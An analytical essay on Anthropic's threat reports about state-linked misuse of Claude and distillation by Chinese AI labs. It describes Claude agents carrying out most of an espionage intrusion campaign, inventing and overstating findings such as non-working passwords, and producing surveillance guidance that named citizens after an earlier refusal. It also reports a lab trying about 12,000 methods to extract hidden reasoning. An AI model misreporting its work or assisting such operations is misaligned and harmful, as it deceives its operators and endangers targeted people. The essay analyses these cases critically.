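Anthropic published three reports in 2025. Most of the state-linked cases come from the second, the August *Threat Intelligence Report*. The table also includes the main case from the first, although Anthropic never confirmed that a government was behind it.

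| Report | Country | Activity | Scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Not confirmed | A commercial service ran political bot accounts whose messages resembled state campaigns | Over 100 bots, which engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts | No post went viral |
| August | North Korea | Workers with false identities got and kept remote technology jobs | "A large number of accounts" | Accounts banned, after some workers had held jobs |
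| August | North Korea | Hackers who target software developers tried to open accounts | Four accounts | Two banned at once, two abandoned, no prompts sent |
| August | China | Hacking of Vietnamese infrastructure | Nine months | Hackers apparently got into telecoms companies and government databases |
| November | China | Espionage against companies and government agencies (GTG-1002) | About 30 targets | A handful of successful intrusions |

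The attribution is firmest in the smallest case, which involved four North Korean accounts. Anthropic only had to match their network addresses and domains to ones that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already tied to a campaign of fake job offers. In the Vietnamese case, Anthropic relied on the hackers' methods, their use of Chinese and their choice of targets, which suited Chinese interests in South-East Asia. A private hacker hoping to sell to the Chinese state could fit the same description.

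Anthropic concluded that the North Korean job-seekers could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude, and that with AI, North Korea no longer had to train them for years. About 61 percent of their activity was work on the visible parts of websites and apps, 26 percent was general programming and 10 percent was preparation for interviews. Some asked Claude to explain very basic commands and workplace small talk. The logs show heavy dependence, but they record only the tasks for which a worker asked for help.

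### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic detected its best-known case of state-linked misuse in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, and on November 13 it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

The hacking group GTG-1002 targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions and named no victims. Some coverage conflated attempted intrusions with successful ones. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that Anthropic had reported at least 30 breaches.

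The group ran Claude Code inside its own framework, which gave tasks to many copies of Claude at once and tracked the results. Human operators chose the targets, and Claude mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to spies. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems, and the final choice of data to take.

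Anthropic put Claude's share at 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work, with perhaps four to six human decisions in each campaign. It gave two examples of how the work divided:

| Task | Claude's time | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

Pairing the shortest human time with the shortest Claude time, and the longest with the longest, gives a human share of about 3 to 5 percent of the time spent on these tasks. That is well below the 10 to 20 percent of effort that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. Either these tasks needed unusually little supervision or the overall figure measures something other than time.

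Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity that it saw through Claude. It could not see what the hackers did elsewhere, which may have included much of the framework building and target selection. People therefore probably did a larger share of the entire operation than estimated.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

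Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not publish its reasons. It described the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and saw signs that the hackers passed their access on to other teams. These features would fit a state intelligence service but are not specific to China.

### The dispute over the campaign

Many security researchers complained that nobody could check the report. Anthropic published no "indicators of compromise", such as the network addresses the hackers used and digital fingerprints of their files. Security companies usually publish these with such a case so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same traces.

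According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist known as djnn wrote that the report "smells like bullshit" and that little of it could be verified. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that the researcher Kevin Beaumont also objected to the missing indicators. The blogger mbgsec (2025) thought Anthropic had withheld information defenders needed while giving capable hackers a blueprint.

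Anthropic had notified the authorities, industry partners and, where it thought appropriate, the affected organisations, so some defenders may have received the indicators privately. The Debrief's *Anthropic's first autonomous AI hack claim exposes the new front* points out that detailed logs might also have helped imitators or complicated a criminal investigation. Those are reasons to withhold some details, but a list of network addresses would have done little to help imitators.

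Other critics doubted that Claude had done so much of the work. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not think the attackers could get AI models "to do what nobody else can do". According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, several researchers had found that agents could not yet complete many-step tasks unaided and were little better at automating attacks than tools that had existed for decades. Anthropic did not help its case by first giving the attack's peak speed as "thousands of requests per second". The next day it corrected its online summary to thousands of requests, often several a second.

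Anthropic partly agreed with the doubters. It told CyberScoop that effective attacks of this kind still required skilled people, though its threat intelligence chief, Jacob Klein, described operators who mostly gave simple oversight commands, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-powered Anthropic hack is just the beginning* accepted the campaign as the start of a new era but stressed that hackers had monitored and reviewed the agents' work. Much of the dispute was over whether "autonomous" fairly described a system whose operators approved each important step.

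The Grugq, a security researcher, asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. The blogger mbgsec wondered why spies who wanted secrecy would not use one of the many Chinese models. CyberScoop raised the possibility that the hackers wanted to signal what they could do. They may also have found Claude Code better than the Chinese alternatives, which would fit Anthropic's view that America was ahead in AI.

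After Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher AI regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that seek rules to hold back their competitors. LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. If Anthropic has a motive to exaggerate, that is a good reason to want proof, but it does not show that any particular claim is false.

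China's foreign ministry said that China opposes hacking and called the report an "accusation made without evidence". Beijing routinely denies such accusations, but many independent researchers also criticized Anthropic for publishing no evidence for its attribution.

Anthropic cited no government or other company that had confirmed the attribution. Reports from around the same time made the campaign more plausible without confirming it:

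- The security firm Volexity concluded in October 2025, with high confidence, that a hacking group it calls UTA0388 was using language models. The Stack describes the group as one of several with suspected links to China. Volexity published indicators, and its evidence included "nonsensical decisions" by the hackers, which recall Claude's invented passwords.
- OpenAI reported that month that hackers had used its models for jobs such as writing basic software to control infected computers.
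- Google reported in November that Russian military hackers were using AI to write malware for use against Ukraine, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025).

### The report of September 2026

Anthropic published its next, far longer collection of cases on September 10, 2026. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including distillation by Chinese developers. The table lists the 17 other cases in which Anthropic linked the users to a government or its defence suppliers. The users in all 17 cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos models.

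| Country | Case | Activity | Scale | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | GTG-14010 | Tracking Uyghurs in Syria and trying to recruit informants | Over 100 WhatsApp groups | Users contacted targets; results unknown |
| China | GTG-14020 | Files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Four parallel lines of work | Daily digests and personal dossiers |
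| China | GTG-14021 | Police and state security monitoring of petitioners and dissidents | Three accounts | One user named 10 citizens for "control" |
| China | GTG-14022 | Official briefings on dissent and foreign news | 15 to more than 30 articles a day | Largely automated reporting |
| China | GTG-17001 | Documents and software for an anti-torpedo system | A proposal of over 200 pages | Not known |
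| China | GTG-17002 | Software for planning attacks on air defences | About 16 modules | A scenario with 12 targets in Taiwan |
| China | GTG-17003 | Research on American directed-energy weapons | A team of three | Briefings meant for senior leaders |
| Russia | GTG-20006 | Espionage against Ukraine and its supporters | More than 20 organisations | Theft of email, drone software and identity records |
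| Russia | GTG-04001 | Covert propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily output | Broadcast on FM radio |
| Russia | GTG-24015 | Writing and editing for state media | Four accounts | Published and broadcast |
| Russia | GTG-27006 | Buying restricted goods for government and defence customers | Five lines of work | Deliveries unclear |
| Iran | GTG-34001 | Propaganda planning for three state bodies | Three accounts | Appeared on channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards |
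| Iran | GTG-34007 | Surveillance tools and analysis for security agencies | 16 accounts | At least one tool in use |
| Iran | GTG-30004 | Profiles of Israelis and Jewish organisations abroad | Hundreds of people | Not known |
| Iran | GTG-30005 | Tracking US warships from public sources | One account | Targeting handbooks |
| UAE | GTG-84002 | A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and UN critics | About 300 fake accounts | Effect unconfirmed |
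| Mali | GTG-50027 | A national phone surveillance system | About 25 million SIM cards | System in place despite the ban |

The surveillance cases bear on Amodei's argument that AI could end dictators' dependence on officials who might refuse orders. One Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs once needed many teams of analysts. By 2026 it was a single office using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) took the cases from China, Iran and Mali as a sign that spying on dissidents is becoming easier for governments.

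Most of the Chinese surveillance work, however, consisted of translating, summarising and filling in official templates. Anthropic saw no novel capabilities in GTG-14022. Models well behind the best, including open-weight models China already has, could do such work. So these cases are better evidence of how China would use AI than of what a 12-to-24-month American lead would prevent.

The misuse also occurs on both sides of the division Amodei draws between the democratic coalition and its adversaries. The United Arab Emirates is a close American partner, yet Anthropic linked Emirati officials with high confidence to a campaign that compiled files on UN investigators. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a system for all three national phone networks that can produce an intelligence file on any number without a court order. The system runs on other models inside the country, so it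 did not stop when the consultant lost the Claude account.

### What the later cases did to the dispute

By September 2026 Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated using GTG-1002's operating method. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) summarised the findings, reporting that humans often oversaw the attacks instead of carrying them out themselves. In one criminal operation, hackers took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Some attackers used frameworks that anyone can download, so researchers no longer need Anthropic's logs to see that agents can run long attacks. Critics doubted this in November 2025, but agents have improved a great deal since then.

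Beaumont's point that the hackers weren't inventing anything new has held up better. Anthropic wrote that none of the operations in the 2026 report relied on an entirely new technique, and that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

Anthropic now publishes indicators for many cases, including the Russian espionage campaign. It said its attribution of that campaign was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Two months earlier, Microsoft had described the same method of spying on hotel guests. Readers can therefore compare parts of this case with other companies' work, which they could not do with GTG-1002.

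The attribution of GTG-1002 looks somewhat weaker in light of another 2026 case. The group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations, scouted foreign government networks and collected American military publications. Anthropic called it an espionage operation and noted that its collection matched state intelligence priorities. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates, and CyberScoop described the group as "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates". One of the two had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

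Anthropic did not claim that the students worked for the state. It also concluded that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, though ten months earlier it had stressed how well-resourced and professional GTG-1002 was. Anthropic may have had much better evidence, such as known state infrastructure, but readers who haven't seen it cannot tell why one group counts as state-sponsored and the other does not.

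### What Claude's logs can show

Logs are good evidence of what a user asked for, when, and what Claude produced. They can also reveal events that nobody has announced. Anthropic learned that a weapons group in northern Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, and that the test had apparently failed, because the group asked Claude about the failure within hours. Investigators can sometimes match Claude's text to published material. For example, a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa was identical to text that Claude had written.

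Identity is harder to establish. Users can lie or exaggerate. One Chinese user falsely claimed to work for an American defence manufacturer. A Russian team building software for attack drones said it had money from the defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged the team to be freelancers. The user may also not be the account holder, because hackers steal customers' access and resellers put many customers through one account. One person whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi, but Moonshot had secretly forwarded the request to Claude.

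Outside evidence supports the attributions most in the Russian cases. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was running the operation in the Central African Republic, and reporters can look up what Russian state media published. Public sources also confirmed the jobs of some of the Iranian propagandists. Anthropic cites no outside investigation for its attribution of any of the seven Chinese cases. It relied on the users' targets, official vocabulary, document templates and account data, and in one case on a user's claim to be an information security officer for the Chinese state. Together, these make an official Chinese connection likely, but only Anthropic and those it briefed privately can examine the material.

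The logs also cover only Claude's part in an operation, so Anthropic could not confirm whether the testimony written for the UN campaign reached its audience or whether the Chinese anti-torpedo proposal reached the navy. The logs don't show what the users would have managed without Claude, either. Anthropic tries to judge how much Claude helped, which it calls "uplift", by speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group that did the same work unaided.

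Some of the details reflect badly on Anthropic, which makes them more believable. It admitted that Claude refused a Chinese police academic's request for a "stability maintenance" report but later produced the guidance that named ten citizens. In another Chinese case, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it.

None of the reports can show how common state-linked misuse is, or which country does most of it. Of the 832 accounts Anthropic analysed from its first year of threat investigations, 67.3 percent had used AI to write malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a review by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This larger group still includes only people Anthropic caught. Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched.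 Careless users, such as the Iranians who named their employers, are more likely to appear in the reports than careful ones.

Anthropic then decides which cases to publish and which governments to name. In five cases of worrying biological research, it did not name the countries because it did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it feared that identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm.

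What counts as misuse depends partly on who the user is. Using Claude from China breaks Anthropic's regional rules whatever the purpose, while American government agencies are paying customers. The reports include a Chinese team that gathered public information about American microwave weapons, but an American team that used Claude to study Chinese weapons from public sources might be an ordinary customer whose work would not appear.

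## Warnings about espionage and the copying of Claude through its outputs

Anthropic has also warned that Chinese developers might take American AI technology instead of matching it through their own work. In 2025 its main public worry was espionage. Its 2026 accusations were about training models on Claude's answers, which is easier than spying.

Amodei warned about espionage at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, saying that China had a record of large-scale industrial espionage and that many of the industry's best methods were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding, but he gave no example.

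He asked for more government help. In its submission to the White House that month, Anthropic had requested channels for sharing threat information with intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for its staff, and new security standards for AI data centres.

Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy also requires it to tighten security as its models become more dangerous. Amodei explained that the next level, ASL-3, would cover models that let an unskilled person do weapons work that otherwise takes something like a doctorate in virology. Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The measures included requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights and limiting how fast data could leave the servers that held them. Anthropic designed this level to protect against criminals and most other attackers, but did not promise that it would stop a state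 intelligence service that singled the company out, the attacker Amodei had described.

### Weights, secrets and answers

Stealing weights, stealing methods and distilling a model require different kinds of access, and American law treats them differently.

| Target | Access needed | Use to the taker | Main US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A break-in, or an insider who can reach the servers | Can run the complete model without the developer's controls | Hacking and trade secret law |
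| Secret methods | A break-in, or an employee who knows them | Can train its own models more cheaply | Trade secret law, including the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 |
| A model's answers | An account | Can train another model to imitate some of its skills | Contract law, plus fraud law if the account is false |

Model weights are large, which makes them harder to steal. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each a copy takes up about 670 gigabytes. If the servers could send out only one megabyte a second, a thief would need nearly eight days to remove it. A thief could send out a few lines of code in an instant, and an employee could simply memorize them.

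Distillation copies a model through its outputs, so it does not require a break-in. The US Copyright Office holds that material generated without human authorship has no copyright, so Anthropic relies mainly on its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin (2026), a Chinese business publication, that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Anthropic asked in May 2026 for a law against such distillation, which suggests that it sees the same gap. But opening accounts with stolen payment cards is a crime whatever the user does with the answers.

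### February 2026: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation on February 23, 2026, when it said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and Claude's reply.

| Developer | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Evidence Anthropic described |
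|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

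MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the 16 million exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent. But TechRadar attributed all the exchanges and all 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies.

DeepSeek made few requests, but they were well chosen. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model. Others asked Claude to score answers, so that the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid censored subjects.

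Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

According to Anthropic, the three developers got around its regional ban by using resellers, which ran large networks of fake accounts and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Any single request could look harmless. Anthropic's sample prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The company became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

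Anthropic also used the disclosure to argue for chip controls. It wrote that observers had mistaken Chinese progress for proof that the controls were failing, and that much of this progress depended on capabilities taken from American models. It added that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. That is true only of the later step of training a model on Claude's answers, because Anthropic and its cloud partners run the chips that produce those answers.

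### June 2026: the letter about Alibaba

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators and White House officials. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said they had focused on software engineering and on long tasks in which Claude works as an agent. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter.

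Alibaba was the first of China's big technology conglomerates that Anthropic had accused. It was also a more awkward target for Washington than a start-up, because it had American approval to buy H200 chips.

### September 2026: seven laboratories

Anthropic's threat report of September 10 covers campaigns by seven developers based in China.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
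| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Collected Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Sent customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers for training |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with some users of coding tools |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Collected and cleaned up Claude's reasoning to train GLM |
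| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own customers' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges |

DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day with Claude in July, a rate that would have matched its entire February total in a little over four hours. This growth came despite the bans and new detection tools that Anthropic announced in February. Some of it may reflect a different kind of use, however, because the July total appears to include requests that DeepSeek forwarded from its own customers.

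Those customers thought they were using DeepSeek. In one case, Anthropic found working login details for a Russian government database in the forwarded requests. Moonshot's customers exposed internal code and passwords from several large Chinese companies in the same way. Anthropic believes the customers did not know their requests were being forwarded, and suspects the practice breaks privacy law and the developers' own terms.

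The developers mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, the text it writes to work through a problem before it answers. Anthropic now shows users a summary instead of the full text, which makes it less useful for training another model. One developer tested over 12,000 requests, each using a different method to get the full text. Most failed, but the developer used the successful ones to start a larger campaign.

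Stronger safeguards seem to have pushed some of this activity to other models. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because of the model's extra protections. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's staff switch to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they considered less well protected. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which the public cannot use.

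### Exchanges per account

Anthropic gave account numbers for only some of the campaigns, but dividing exchanges by accounts shows how differently they worked.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | 16 million | 24,000 | About 670, over an unstated period |
| Alibaba, June letter | Nearly 29 million | Nearly 25,000 | About 1,150, over up to three months |
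| Alibaba, busiest day, September report | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 in a day |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 in ten days |
| Zhipu's collection of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 in ten days |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 in 20 days |

On its busiest day, Alibaba's operation sent about one request per account every 100 seconds around the clock, far more than one person would type. Moonshot's forwarded traffic averaged fewer than six requests per account per day, which looks like ordinary use. A programmer who relies on Claude could reach the February average of 670 requests per account within weeks. The averages alone don't prove distillation, so Anthropic's case depends on the content of the requests and the links between accounts.

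Anthropic's two totals for Alibaba are hard to reconcile, and it did not explain the difference. It counted nearly 29 million exchanges for April to June and then over 151 million for May to July. At Alibaba's peak rate, the extra 122 million would have taken at least 41 days. Either the campaign ran near its peak for weeks after the period covered by the letter, or Anthropic later traced much more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

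Resellers also complicate the count. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second group carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well, so it had to decide which company each request came from. It has not published a margin of error.

### Who can check the attribution

Anthropic attributed all these campaigns to specific companies with high confidence. Some of its evidence would be hard to explain if those companies weren't involved. Customers' conversations with Kimi appeared in Claude's logs, and Alibaba's operators used Claude to help build the company's internal systems for developing models. An unrelated reseller might pass on such material but would have little reason to produce it.

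Outsiders have only Anthropic's description of this evidence. Anthropic published no network addresses or account records for the distillation cases, although it did for several of the hacking cases. It said it had shared technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and that unnamed industry partners had seen the same activity in some of the February cases.

The best outside support came on September 8, two days before Anthropic's report, when three US agencies issued an advisory about six Chinese companies. It named five of Anthropic's seven: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. It added StepFun, a developer in Shanghai, and left out SenseTime and Xiaomi. But only the American developers hold the full logs, and Caixin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation. The agencies have their own intelligence sources, but they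 did not make clear how much of the advisory came from those sources rather than from the American developers.

The two accounts also differ on which Claude model Moonshot used. According to Caixin, the agencies accused Moonshot of taking significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that alarmed Washington in July. Anthropic's report describes Moonshot using mainly Opus, and the only attempt to copy Fable that it describes is Zhipu's. The agencies may have had other information, or Moonshot may have bought Fable's answers from a reseller, but neither account resolves the difference.

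### What the US government did

The House Foreign Affairs Committee acted first. On April 22, 2026, it approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill. The bill protects only closed-source, American-owned models. Legisletter's *H.R. 8283*, a summary of its contents, describes three main steps:

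- The government would report to Congress on attempts to extract American models, within 210 days and then annually for three years.
- The State Department would publish a list of the people and companies responsible.
- A committee led by the Commerce Department would vote on whether to add them, and affiliates they own 50 percent or more of, to the Entity List.

The bill would also authorise sanctions. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost to agencies at $35 million through 2031, a small sum for a programme that would have to identify anonymous customers of several companies. Lawmakers were still considering such measures in September.

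The day after the committee's vote, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent a memo to the heads of government departments. Asia Times quotes him accusing foreign entities, "principally based in China", of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract American models' capabilities. The administration promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the American think tank IAPS, objected that the White House still needed ways to hold the culprits accountable and a policy on the link between distillation and access to chips.

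The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, in a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, TechRadar reported. On June 5 the White House ordered agencies to partner with companies against distillation.

An interagency committee had recommended adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before Trump's visit to China, according to a Reuters report summarised by TechRadar. DeepSeek's alleged help to the Chinese military was among the reasons for listing it, so the case did not depend on distillation. In July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions on Chinese companies that steal intellectual property.

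In their September 8 advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy and listed the American models each had targeted, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, which noted that knowing about the campaigns is not the same as directing them.

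The agencies also wrote that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million cost figure excluded the cost of data it obtained through distillation. But that figure is for V3, and according to Caixin's account of the advisory, DeepSeek used the data to train R1.

The agencies advised American developers to improve detection, share intelligence, and quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web criticised this last recommendation because a company would sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who would receive worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic had said in February that it was working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers.

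The advisory imposed no penalties. The agencies issued it weeks before Xi was due in Washington, and Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) suggested that it might speed up Congress's work on penalties.

### Replies from China and from industry

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treated the White House memo as an attempt to keep access to advanced AI aligned with American interests.

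China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest official reply on September 9. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and distillation a "neutral technical means" that companies everywhere use, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The spokesperson accused Washington of double standards, since some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry offered talks and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

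Anthropic objects to distillation done without permission and through deception, and does not dispute that the practice is common. The ministry misses this in its comparison with American companies, because Chinese developers publish their models for others to use, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation. In Xinhua's account, the spokesperson did not address the false accounts or stolen payment cards.

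The companies have said little. None of the six named in the advisory responded to reporters' requests for comment that week. DeepSeek had partly answered an earlier form of the charge in 2025, when it told the scientists reviewing its R1 paper for Nature that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. That denial did not cover Claude, and DeepSeek acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by AI.

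American companies are divided. On July 24 Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The signatories called distillation essential for testing and improving models, and asked policymakers to address unlawful extraction with targeted legal and commercial measures instead of broad restrictions. Meta then released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and highlighted its use of distillation in training. The signatories have interests of their own, since Nvidia sells chips to developers everywhere and Meta and Hugging Face benefit from open models. But as they warned in the letter, a rule that treated distillation itself as theft would cover much ordinary research.

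### Anthropic's own training data

Critics call Anthropic hypocritical for objecting when others train on Claude's outputs, because it trained Claude on text by people who had not agreed to it. Fortune (2026) covered the February accusations partly as a question of where "industry standard practice begins".

In the best-known example, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use under copyright law, but that Anthropic's keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

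In both disputes, a company trained models on someone else's text without permission, and the clearest legal trouble came from how it got the text. Anthropic used pirate libraries, and the Chinese developers, if Anthropic is right, used fraudulent accounts. The book authors had a stronger claim to ownership than Anthropic does, because their books were under copyright and Claude's answers probably are not. Anthropic could reply that a novelist does not compete with Claude in the way that Qwen or Kimi does, though many writers would dispute that.

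Anthropic's own record weakens any claim that training on another party's words without consent is wrong in itself. The company has mostly avoided that claim by defining illicit distillation as covert, unauthorised and industrial in scale. Its record does not make the accusations of fraud less likely to be true, nor does it affect the security argument that China's government should not gain these capabilities.

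## Why Chinese models stay close behind American ones

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but too few chips, and that they stay close by getting around export controls and distilling American models, or training on their answers. Stopping both practices could open the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants if they account for most of Chinese models' performance, but the lead would be much smaller if talent accounts for most of it.

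### How far behind they are

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking a Chinese model's score on a set of tests and finding when an American model first reached it. The result depends on which tests and models they use and when they make the comparison.

Amodei said in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 came 7 to 10 months after a Claude model that was at least as good. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored V3 at 94.1 on its composite of four benchmarks, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

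Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a shorter lag for the latest models, using an index designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. A lag measured this way grows daily until a better open-weight model is released, so a launch-day figure makes open-weight models look closer than they usually are.

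The research organisation Epoch AI averages out these swings. It estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. It previously estimated a gap of three months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that closed models lead open-weight models by 4.4 months. The estimate is based on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). For open-weight models, the length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months.

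The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a larger gap. It tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In CAISI's method, the chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and CAISI estimates both from all the results together. On its ability scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

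The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of only two months. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics competitions, but it scored 44 percent against 60 on an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, and 46 against 63 on private abstract-reasoning puzzles. CAISI had fixed its list of tests before seeing any results.

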